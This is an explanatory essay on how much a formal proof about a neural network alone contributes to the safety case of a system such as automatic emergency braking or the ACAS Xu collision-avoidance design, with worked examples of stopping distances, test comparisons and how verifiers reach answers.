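# Whether verifying a neural network on its own contributes to the safety of the system that uses it

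## The network, the system around it and the question in dispute

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit meets its specification. Chip designers routinely use it, and in recent years researchers have applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. A verification tool takes a network and a statement about it. If the tool succeeds, it returns either a proof that the statement holds for every input in a stated range or a specific input for which the statement fails.

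Cars, aircraft and other machines now contain such networks. The safety claims people care about concern the whole machine, such as that a car stops before it hits anyone or that two aircraft never come too close. An assessor is the person or body that judges whether the evidence supports such a claim. The developer may give the assessor a proof about the network alone, and specialists disagree over how much that proof should count.

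### Where the network sits

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses an automatic emergency braking system as its example. A camera films the road, and a neural network trained to detect obstacles processes each image. Engineers call this a perception network because it turns raw sensor data into a description of the world. Its output goes to a controller, here an ordinary program, which sets acceleration and braking based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The brakes, the transmission and the rest of the vehicle make up the plant, the physical system under control, which engineers describe with equations of motion. The environment is everything outside the car, including the vehicle in front and the lighting.

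Braking slows the car, which changes the distance to the obstacle and therefore the next picture. The parts form a closed loop because each output changes the next input. One wrong output may do no harm if the next output corrects it while there is still room to brake, but a run of small errors may end in a crash.

In other systems, such as the aircraft system described below, the network itself is the controller, and its input is a few measured numbers rather than the pictures that the braking network receives.

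### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

For example, a house's thermostat might contain a small network. Every minute the network receives a temperature reading from a sensor in the hall and outputs "boiler on" or "boiler off". The boiler warms the hall, which changes the next reading, so this is also a closed loop. The owner wants the water pipes never to freeze during the winter. This is a system requirement, a safety statement about the whole system in its environment.

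A network property states that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the thermostat, one such property is "for every reading between −20 and 5 degrees, the output is boiler on". A component proof is a formal proof of such a property for one network, taken alone. The thermostat's component proof stays valid even if someone hangs the sensor over a radiator or the boiler runs out of oil, but the pipes may freeze in either case.

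A common network property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the output beyond a stated limit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a widely cited verification tool of the same name, defines a network that sorts inputs into classes as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates are each within δ of those of x. For the thermostat, with x at 3 degrees and δ at half a degree, every reading from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees would switch the boiler on.

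*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) observes that specifications for a network usually constrain its outputs, while specifications for a system with a network as controller usually constrain the states of the plant. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a process that starts from a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ, and checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. In a proof about the network alone, S is only the network and E is reduced to the input set X.

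Falsification is a directed search, usually in simulation, for a run that violates a system requirement. For the house, an engineer would simulate many winters with different outdoor temperatures and open windows, steering each new trial towards the conditions that had brought the pipes closest to freezing. Dreossi and colleagues define the task as finding a starting state and a sequence of inputs whose simulated run breaks the specification. Failing to find such a run does not prove that the system meets the specification. They accept this because they think one cannot expect a proof of correctness for the systems they study, which can include parts whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

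In many industries, all this evidence goes into a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), British defence guidance from ASEMS, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". For automated vehicles, *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses the softer standard "acceptably safe". For the house, the safety case would be the file explaining why the family can leave it empty in January, with the boiler inspection, a note on where the sensor hangs and perhaps the component proof.

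*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the use of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and lists current users in the rail, nuclear, medical and automotive industries. Safety cases have begun to cover machine learning too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system.

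### Emergency braking

In Dreossi and colleagues' braking example, the system requirement is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead. Regulators write similar requirements. The American standard for new light vehicles, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead of it in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Cars must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. None of these requirements mentions a neural network. A manufacturer could comply using radar and no learned component, as long as the car met the requirements.

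On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency responsible for the standard, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Braking when nothing is there is also dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report from the trucking press, relays drivers' complaints that the shadow of an overpass had set off the brakes. Those complaints concern heavy trucks, which the light-vehicle standard does not cover, but any system that brakes based on sensor data can make the same mistake.

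The perception network is the hard part to verify. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1000×600×3) different values, a number with more than four million digits. Only a tiny fraction of those images look like roads, and nobody has a formula that identifies them.

### ACAS Xu

The other system, ACAS Xu, has far simpler inputs, which is one reason verification researchers have worked on it so much. It is a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft and belongs to the ACAS X family, which engineers developed to succeed the system now mandatory on large airliners. ACAS Xu tells the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) whether to turn away from another aircraft (the intruder). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) credits the design to a standards group, RTCA SC-147.

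Its designers treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action carries a penalty and leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They used it to compute a score for every possible advisory in every state on a grid, and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table first ran to hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid cut it by a factor of 180, to a little over 2 gigabytes. That is still too large for older avionics, for which they judged anything under 120 megabytes small enough. Newer computers could hold it easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

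So Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table. One large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long as a table lookup, and the system has one second between advisories to evaluate many possible states for up to 30 intruders. They split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. In the version that verification researchers use, each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, though Julian and colleagues' paper gives 45 per layer. Every neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The 45 networks together take less than 3 megabytes.

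Seven quantities describe an encounter:

| Input | Unit | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | feet | fed to the network |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | fed to the network |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | fed to the network |
| Speed of the ownship | feet per second | fed to the network |
| Speed of the intruder | feet per second | fed to the network |
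| Time to loss of vertical separation | seconds | selects the network |
| Previous advisory | one of five | selects the network |

Once a second, the system selects a network using the last two quantities and feeds it the other five. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second. The ownship then turns or flies on, the geometry changes, and the next cycle may use a different network.

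In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) require the system to prevent near mid-air collisions, which they define as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They found that such collisions can occur.

A network property that Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the 45 networks, by contrast, covers cases where the intruder is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship, with the ownship's speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For every such input, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, so the network advises a turn. This isn't evidence that the aircraft miss each other. They approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in under a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second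 moves the ownship sideways by about 20 feet in that time, so there is a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises. The property is still a sensible check on the network, since a network that failed it would be badly wrong.

The networks are a subject of research. In 2018 *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* described the US Federal Aviation Administration as exploring them, but Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the operational logic resides in certified lookup tables. They also compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in 57 to 70 per cent of states where it called for a turn.

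Those last figures need careful interpretation. The networks may have learned from an earlier version of the table, since Julian and colleagues trained on a grid of 120 million points in all, whereas Boniol and colleagues describe five tables of nearly 90 million states each. Departing from the table is also not always dangerous. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. The figures still show that a high average score can hide poor agreement with the table in the states where the system has to act.

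### The two positions

On one view, an assessor can learn little about safety from proofs about an isolated network. Seshia and colleagues suggest that formally specifying a learned component's behaviour may be unnecessary, and that engineers should start by specifying the behaviour of the entire system.

On the other view, proofs about components can be used to build an argument about the whole system. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their technique with an earlier analysis of safe regions for a table-based controller, to verify that following the networks' advisories keeps aircraft apart. They did not claim to have shown that ACAS Xu avoids collisions. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) takes the same view and uses ACAS Xu as a case study.

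If proofs took no time or labour, an assessor could ask for all of them and the disagreement would have no practical consequence. Katz and colleagues' runs on ten ACAS Xu properties took a little over ten days of computation in total, excluding five network checks that timed out. Checking local robustness around a single input point took four hours at the widest setting they tried. They used a proof-of-concept program from 2017, and the tools have improved a good deal since. Tran and Xiang describe a method that its developers have applied to image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. Computing time is probably no longer the main burden for networks as small as the ACAS Xu ones. Someone still has to write the property, justify the input set and explain to the assessor what the result means for the aircraft, and the people who can do that are often the ones who would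 otherwise build the simulator and search for crashes.

A developer with six months left before certification has to decide how much of that time to spend on component proofs and how much on system tests, since neither can simply replace the other. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters, running the full loop until a collision or a miss, but wrote that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. A component proof covers every state in its input set, but it covers only the network's output and not what the system does with it.

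## Fixing the safety claim first: the case against isolated network proofs

Before anyone can prove something about a network, someone has to specify what to prove. This is so hard for the perception network in the emergency braking system that it led to the main argument against isolated network proofs.

### Why start from the whole car

Suppose the system S to be verified is only the perception network. Its task is to recognise pedestrians and vehicles, so the requirement Φ would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which of all possible images show one. The definition would have to handle cases such as a child half hidden by a parked van, a person in a wheelchair and a figure on a bus-stop poster. Seshia and colleagues consider such a definition extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. A formula that classified every image correctly could replace the network in the car.

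Machine-learning engineers don't need a formula for correct behaviour because they work from examples. People label a large set of photographs, and the labels define correct behaviour for those photographs only, whereas a proof requires a statement that covers every input in its range.

The requirement on the whole car is much easier to write. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, express it in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time:

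G_[0,T] ( ‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2 )

Here G means "at every moment", [0,T] is the length of the run, x_ego is the position of the car, x_obs is the position of the obstacle, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The car must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle throughout the run. The formula uses positions rather than pixels, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. A simulator already stores the position of every pedestrian, and on a test track an engineer can measure it.

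In the first version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues therefore advised engineers to start instead from the entire system, which they expected to be easier to specify in many, if not most, cases.

A requirement on the whole car needs a model of the traffic around it, and Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that environment modelling is among the main obstacles to verified AI. When engineers verify a device driver, they can let the environment do anything the interface permits and show that the driver still works correctly. If they let the surrounding traffic do anything, the proof fails, because another motorist can always swerve into a stationary car. Seshia and colleagues warn that such a permissive model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. Somebody therefore has to decide what to assume about other motorists and pedestrians, and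 justify those assumptions.

This still looks like a good exchange for an assessor, because people can measure how hard cars brake and how fast pedestrians walk, and they can argue about the figures. It is hard to see how anyone would start writing the definition in pixels.

The argument has less force when the network's inputs are a few measured quantities. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers and imitate a lookup table, so the network's output for any state on the grid can be compared with the table's entry. Katz and colleagues could write their ten properties without defining what an aircraft looks like. The near-head-on property described earlier was easy to write, but it had almost no bearing on the system requirement.

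### From "may be unnecessary" to a partial specification

Even in 2016, Seshia and colleagues saw some value in analysing the component. They wrote that specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary", but in the same passage they granted that a formal specification of the network's interface is useful for testing the network. They thought an inexact "likely specification" could suffice, which a program would infer from recorded behaviour, a technique called specification mining. For the braking network, such a program might infer that the reported distance to a vehicle never changes by more than 3 metres from one image to the next.

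A rule of this kind can be wrong in odd cases and still be useful in a test, since a false alarm wastes an hour or two of the tester's time. But it is a poor target for a proof, because the tool would be proving a statement that somebody only guessed was the right one.

They also saw a use for abstraction, which replaces a component with a simpler model that keeps only the features that matter, so that a tool can analyse the whole system. If a learned component outputs an estimate of its uncertainty, they wanted the system model to include it. Building such an abstraction requires studying the component.

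Seshia and colleagues revised the paper in 2017 and again in 2020. The latest version is clearer about the role of component analysis and drops the remark that a component specification may be unnecessary. It advises engineers to first specify the end-to-end behaviour, either of the closed loop or of a smaller sub-system that contains the network and can be specified precisely. Engineers then work backwards from this requirement to constraints on the network's inputs and outputs that guarantee it. These constraints, which need not be human-readable, form a partial specification against which engineers can analyse the network alone. The paper's closing table summarises this advice as "Start at System Level, Derive Component Specifications".

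In the same version, Seshia and colleagues call compositional reasoning essential for applying formal methods to large AI systems. In compositional reasoning, engineers verify each part against its own specification and then show that the specifications together imply the system requirement. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the doubts about specifying perception, because verifying the parts requires a specification for each one. When they wrote, no theory of such component contracts existed for AI-based systems, and they asked for methods that work when some of the specifications are incomplete.

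So Seshia and colleagues disagree with Katz and colleagues less than the 2016 wording suggests. Both groups want to use facts about components in an argument about the system. Seshia and colleagues insist on starting from the system requirement and using it to decide what is worth proving about the network. If someone instead chooses a property because the tool can handle it, that property may turn out to matter, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

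### Errors that do no harm

Much research on the reliability of neural networks concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network mislabels them. A proof of local robustness rules out such inputs in the neighbourhood of one image. In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues also argue that most of this research ignores the system around the network, and that "not all misclassifications are made equal".

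They illustrate this with the braking system, using image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They generated road scenes, varying the distance to the vehicle ahead, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. One classifier, Inception-v3, mislabelled some of the scenes. An error rate counts each of these mistakes equally, but their consequences for safety differ. In one scene, the vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that missing it could break the minimum-distance requirement.

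Two images of synthetic scenes cannot show how often errors are harmless, but they are enough to show that some are. This matters when a developer decides how to spend verification time. Proving local robustness around the image of the distant vehicle may take as much time as proving it around the image of the near vehicle, but only the near vehicle can cause a crash. In their 2020 revision, Seshia and colleagues also observe that verifying a network's robustness requires a model of the surrounding system, because the context determines which changes to the input matter.

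Dreossi and colleagues argue that engineers should look first at changes that could arise on a road, such as a darker evening or a vehicle in an unusual position, and at errors that could make the car violate its safety requirement. They still consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying where somebody might attack the system on purpose, since an attacker can produce patterns that no weather or lighting would.

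### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The safety claim that an assessor must judge has the form "system S in environment E meets requirement Φ", where Φ concerns the whole system.
2. Engineers can usually write Φ without mentioning the network.
3. A component proof establishes only that for every input in a set X, the network's output lies in a set Y.
4. For a perceptual task, nobody can write a network property that captures the whole task, so any property that a tool proves covers only part of it.
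5. A network can have the property while the system violates Φ.
6. A network can lack the property while the system meets Φ.
7. Therefore a component proof does not by itself show that the system is safe, and a failed component proof does not by itself show that the system is unsafe. Engineers should write Φ first and use it to choose what to prove.

Most of the weight rests on steps 5 and 6, and some arithmetic about one car is enough to support both.

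The car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. There is a half-second delay between the camera taking an image and the brakes taking effect. Once the network reports an obstacle, the controller brakes until the car stops. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the car's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. On a dry road it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Suppose the car must always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

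Suppose a tool has proved that the network reports an obstacle for every image in X that shows a stationary vehicle in the lane at 45 metres or less, and that X includes images of dry and wet roads. Suppose also that the network detects nothing beyond 45 metres. On a dry road, the car starts to react at 45 metres and stops with 10 metres to spare. On a wet road, it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to react and 50 to brake. It has only 45 metres in total and hits the vehicle at about 39 km/h. The network satisfied the proved property in both cases, so this property is not sufficient for safety.

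The car can also meet the safety requirement when the property is false. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second, so the car moves one metre between images, and the network misses the vehicle in the first four images after the 45-metre mark. These misses make the property false, and a verification tool could correctly return any of the four images as a counterexample. On the dry road, the car still starts to react at 41 metres and stops 6 metres short, which meets the requirement. A stricter property, such as correct detection out to 150 metres, could fail in thousands of images without bringing this car any closer to a collision.

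The proof still contributes to the safety argument. An argument that the car is safe on dry roads needs four facts: the speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, the delay never exceeds half a second, the brakes always deliver 8 metres per second squared, and the network always reports a stationary vehicle before the car is within 40 metres of it. If nobody establishes the last of these, the argument is incomplete. The component proof is like a brake test, which is still worth doing even though excellent brakes do not make a car safe if nothing applies them.

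The developer could also fill the gap in the safety argument without a proof, by providing test results on a large set of images or adding a radar that triggers the brakes independently of the network. Whether a proof is the better choice depends on how much it costs and how much doubt it removes compared with these alternatives.

The 40 metres is the car's stopping distance plus the 5 metres specified in the requirement. Deriving it this way is a small example of what Seshia and colleagues recommend in the latest version of their paper. The calculation doesn't resolve the difficulty they originally raised, though. Someone must still specify which images belong to X, and nobody has a formula for "shows a stationary vehicle in the lane".

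### The position in 2026

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) restates the system-first view for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, the much larger, general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image-understanding systems. In this research agenda, which draws on discussions at a research seminar, they argue for a shift from evaluating models to assuring systems. In their view, even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when somebody connects it to the requirements of the system that uses the model.

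They say that before a local property counts towards the safety of the system, engineers must justify the property's assumptions, the interfaces between the parts, and the transformations that data undergo on the way. The rain in the example above broke an assumption about the tyres, not the network.

An interface includes the format of a message, but Zheng and colleagues also include units, coordinate systems, the period for which a reading is valid and the treatment of unknown objects. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a tool has proved that the estimate is never wrong by more than a metre. The network measures from the camera behind the windscreen, while the controller treats the number as the distance from the front bumper, 2 metres further forward. The proof is valid and the controller works as designed, but the car stops 2 metres too close.

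A transformation turns one representation into another, for instance a list of detected objects into the statement "the lane ahead is clear". Zheng and colleagues point out that an error at this stage can produce output in the correct format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. If the program that writes "the lane ahead is clear" discards objects below a certain size, the system can miss a child even when the network has been proven to detect children.

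The agenda explicitly includes verifying neural networks. It recommends that engineers do so where the result can be used directly in an argument about the system, and it cites existing tools for perception and control networks as sources of usable component results. It also cites a case in which researchers verified a learned controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle.

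Component properties are also useful when a developer retrains a network after the first approval. If the new network still has the properties that the rest of the system relies on, engineers may not need to verify the complete system again. Simulation results from the old system can't be reused in this way, because the new network may behave differently in every run.

This position rests on argument rather than measurement. Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence as an open research challenge, so their paper gives assessors no rule for how much justification is enough.

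### Whether component results predict system results

The examples so far show that an assessment of a network alone can differ from an assessment of the system that uses it. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examines experimentally how often this happens with networks that steer a car. It uses tests rather than proofs, but it makes the same comparison between the network alone and the network in its control loop.

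The researchers took three publicly available networks, named Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network receives images from a camera at the front of the car and returns a steering angle. In the offline test, they fed a network a fixed sequence of images and compared its output with the correct angle for each. In the online test, the network steered a car in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, so each output changed the next image.

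Each scenario set values for 32 attributes, such as road type, weather, speed and the presence of buildings. Ninety scenarios were enough to include every pair of attribute values at least once, and the researchers ran all three networks through all ninety, offline and online. A network failed offline if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more, and online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

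| Network | Passed both tests | Failed both tests | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

Across the three networks, the car strayed too far in 224 of 270 runs. The offline test predicted 74 of these failures and missed 150. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that offline testing is too optimistic. The totals suggest that passing the offline test in a scenario gave hardly any more reason to trust a network there, because 77 per cent of the runs that passed offline failed online, compared with 83 per cent of all runs.

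A bad offline result seems more informative than a good one. Of the 76 runs with large offline errors, 74 failed online, but the cars failed so often overall that 76 runs picked at random would have contained about 63 failures. The paper's abstract states that large offline errors always led to severe safety violations online, but the table has two exceptions. Both were very close to the limits, and the researchers attribute them to short roads on which the car had no time to drift further.

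Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the offline limit of 2.5 degrees as the error that carries a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, the slowest speed on their normal roads. At 60 km/h, the same error would carry it two metres. The limit was therefore lenient in the faster scenarios, and some of the 150 missed failures may be due more to the limit than to offline testing itself. They report that halving the limit changes the counts but leaves many disagreements, with the offline results still more optimistic. They also calculated a rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on a limit. It would be 1 if a larger error always went with a larger deviation and 0 if there were no consistent relation. For each of the three networks it was below 0.5.

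They attribute the gap between offline and online results to the closed loop, in which each of the network's outputs affects the next image it receives. In one scenario the network's offline error stayed below 1 degree for every image, yet online the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The offline images come from a car that follows the road correctly whatever the network outputs, so an error on one image has no effect on the next, whereas online small errors add up. Zheng and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, writing that system failures frequently arise from sequences of decisions that each look plausible.

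Since a single simulation could take 20 to 30 minutes, the researchers also looked for conditions under which the faster offline test could replace it. They extended the experiments to more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, and used a program to search for rules of the form "on this kind of road, the two tests agree". The best rule held in 71 per cent of cases and applied to only one network. On curved roads, the tests disagreed 95 per cent of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur, which handled bends so poorly that both tests detected the problem. An engineer with a fourth network could not use these rules to decide which simulations to skip.

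Any assessor would consider these networks weak. Udacity tested them on real-world footage that shows only sunny weather, whereas the scenarios included snow and rain. Chauffeur also did worse on simulated images than on comparable real ones. All three networks turn images directly into steering commands, with no separate controller that might correct an error. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a commercial braking system. However, small errors can accumulate whatever the quality of the networks, because each output affects the next input, although better networks may limit this.

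### What carries over from tests to proofs

If an offline test misses a failure only because nobody tried the right image, an attempted proof over an input set X containing that image would find the failure. Ul Haq and colleagues' results give no reason to doubt this advantage of proof over testing.

A proof about the network alone may not exclude failures that arise from the loop. Suppose a tool proved that a network's steering error never exceeds 1 degree for any image in X. If the errors are all to the left, a car at 30 km/h moves a metre off centre in about seven seconds, by the simple calculation above. The proof allows this because it limits the size of each error but not its direction. A more useful property would be that the network steers to the right whenever the car is left of centre. An engineer is unlikely to think of this property without first considering how the car drifts.

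A related problem arises if the engineer builds X only from images taken at the centre of the lane. Images from a car that has drifted half a metre then fall outside X, so the proof no longer applies just when the car needs correcting. Including views from every position in the lane avoids this, but somebody has to require them.

The finding that large offline errors accompanied online failures does not apply to a failed proof, because Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole drive, whereas a verification tool that refutes a property returns a single input. At 20 images a second, one wrong output lasts a twentieth of a second. It may be as harmless as the mislabelled vehicle in the distance, or it may belong to a region of wrong outputs that the car would take several seconds to cross. An engineer can find out by placing the simulated car where the camera would have taken that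 image and running the closed-loop simulation from there.

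## Reading a network proof: what was proved, for which inputs and about which software

A supplier who has verified a network can give the assessor the network file, a file stating the property, and the verification tool's answer, which is often a single word. Whether that answer supports a safety claim depends on how the property is worded, which inputs it covers, how the tool reached the answer, and whether the verified file matches the software in the vehicle.

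### The property

A verification tool's one-word answer can mislead readers. Many tools accept properties in a format called VNN-LIB. The engineer describes a violation in this format, and the tool searches for an input that matches it. The answer "sat", short for "satisfiable", therefore means that the network violates the property, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that engineers have to negate the property by hand. A robustness statement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of the specification file. Mistakes are possible because conventions differ between networks. ACAS Xu, for example, chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers usually choose the label with the highest. An engineer who overlooked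 this could get a valid proof of the wrong statement. A 2026 version of the file format has a formal grammar, which removes some ambiguity, but a person still has to compare the file with the intended property.

In defining robustness, Katz and colleagues use δ for the permitted change in the input, while Cordeiro and colleagues use it for the permitted change in the output. Under Katz and colleagues' definition, a network is robust even around an image it mislabels, as long as it gives all the neighbouring images the same wrong label. An assessor should therefore ask for a property that names the correct label.

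In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a weaker property called targeted robustness, which rules out only one particular wrong label. For the braking network, a supplier might prove that small changes to the input never make the network label a vehicle as "clear road". The network could still confuse cars with vans, but the proof would exclude the error that matters for braking.

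### The inputs

For an image network, the input set X usually consists of small boxes, each around one recorded image. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers use these boxes to approximate the images the network will receive in operation, because nobody has a formula for those images.

Researchers often test their tools on images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the box is at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 dimensions, while the space of all images is 1 wide. The box therefore fills at most

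0.2^784 ≈ 10^−548

of the space. A million such boxes would fill no more than 10^−542.

Volume is the wrong measure of a local robustness proof, so these numbers are a weaker objection than they seem. Almost every point in the space is an image of random noise, which no camera will produce in normal use, and Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour there. A box can also grow enormously in volume and still leave out ordinary changes to an image. Doubling the permitted change from 0.1 to 0.2 can multiply the volume by 2^784, or about 10^236, but the larger box still excludes the same digit moved one pixel to the side, because pixels at the edge of a stroke then change from nearly black to nearly white.

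An assessor needs to know how much of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to operate) the proof covers. Suppose a supplier has proved robustness around 10,000 road images, of which 9,700 show dry roads by day and 300 show dry roads at night. None of the 10,000 proofs covers rain. The assessor should ask for the number of images proved in each condition and the number for which the proof attempt failed.

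Even in a well-covered condition, a new photograph will hardly ever fall inside one of the boxes, because it would have to match a recorded image to within 0.1 in every pixel. The proofs show that the network's answers are stable close to the recorded images. For all other images, the assessor has to assume that the recorded ones are representative, as with ordinary test results.

Grese and Pasareanu describe one of several ways to cover more inputs. Their method groups similar images with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. They expect these regions to be larger than the boxes around single images. They also suggest that a safety controller could check during operation whether the current input lies in a verified region.

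Another approach describes the changes physically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual contest between verification tools, and some of its benchmarks work this way. In one, the input set covers what a camera would see if it moved or turned by only a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

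A second benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its designers attached a generator, another network that produces such images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. A tool can verify the pair as one network with four inputs, so X is a range of positions and headings, and the share of the operating range that X covers is a meaningful measure. However, the proof applies only to images from the generator, so somebody also has to show that these resemble real camera images.

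Coverage is much less of a problem for networks with only a few measured inputs. Another benchmark uses networks with two to six inputs, and its input sets are the entire bounded state space of the controlled system.

### How a verifier reaches its answer

A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

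The property to prove is that y is at least 0 for all permitted inputs.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value each part can take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output of the first ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU outputs between 0 and 1. The lowest value of y therefore seems to be 0 − 1 = −1, and the tool fails to prove the property.

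The method hasn't found a violation either. For y to be −1, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 0 while x₁ − x₂ was 1, and no permitted input meets both conditions. The bound is too low because the method treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

A better method splits the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, the second ReLU outputs 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
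- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. Then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.

In the second case, the tool has to keep the formulas and simplify them, because plain intervals would again give −1. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the tool has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

If the property had been "y is at least 0.1", the tool could have returned x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, because y is then 0. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

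Each ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Practical tools calculate bounds first, split only where the bounds are too loose, and discard a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to decide it. This is called branch and bound, and the best tools in the 2026 contest use it with bounds that are linear formulas instead of fixed numbers.

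In standard terms, a verifier is sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms every property that holds (Luo and Liu, 2026, *From Decoupled to Coupled*). Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the small network shows. Completeness usually assumes unlimited time. The developers of the verifier PyRAT, for example, describe it as complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false "given enough time" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

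An assessor will therefore see three outcomes: proved, counterexample and unknown. "Unknown" includes runs that reached the time limit, and it is not evidence for or against the property.

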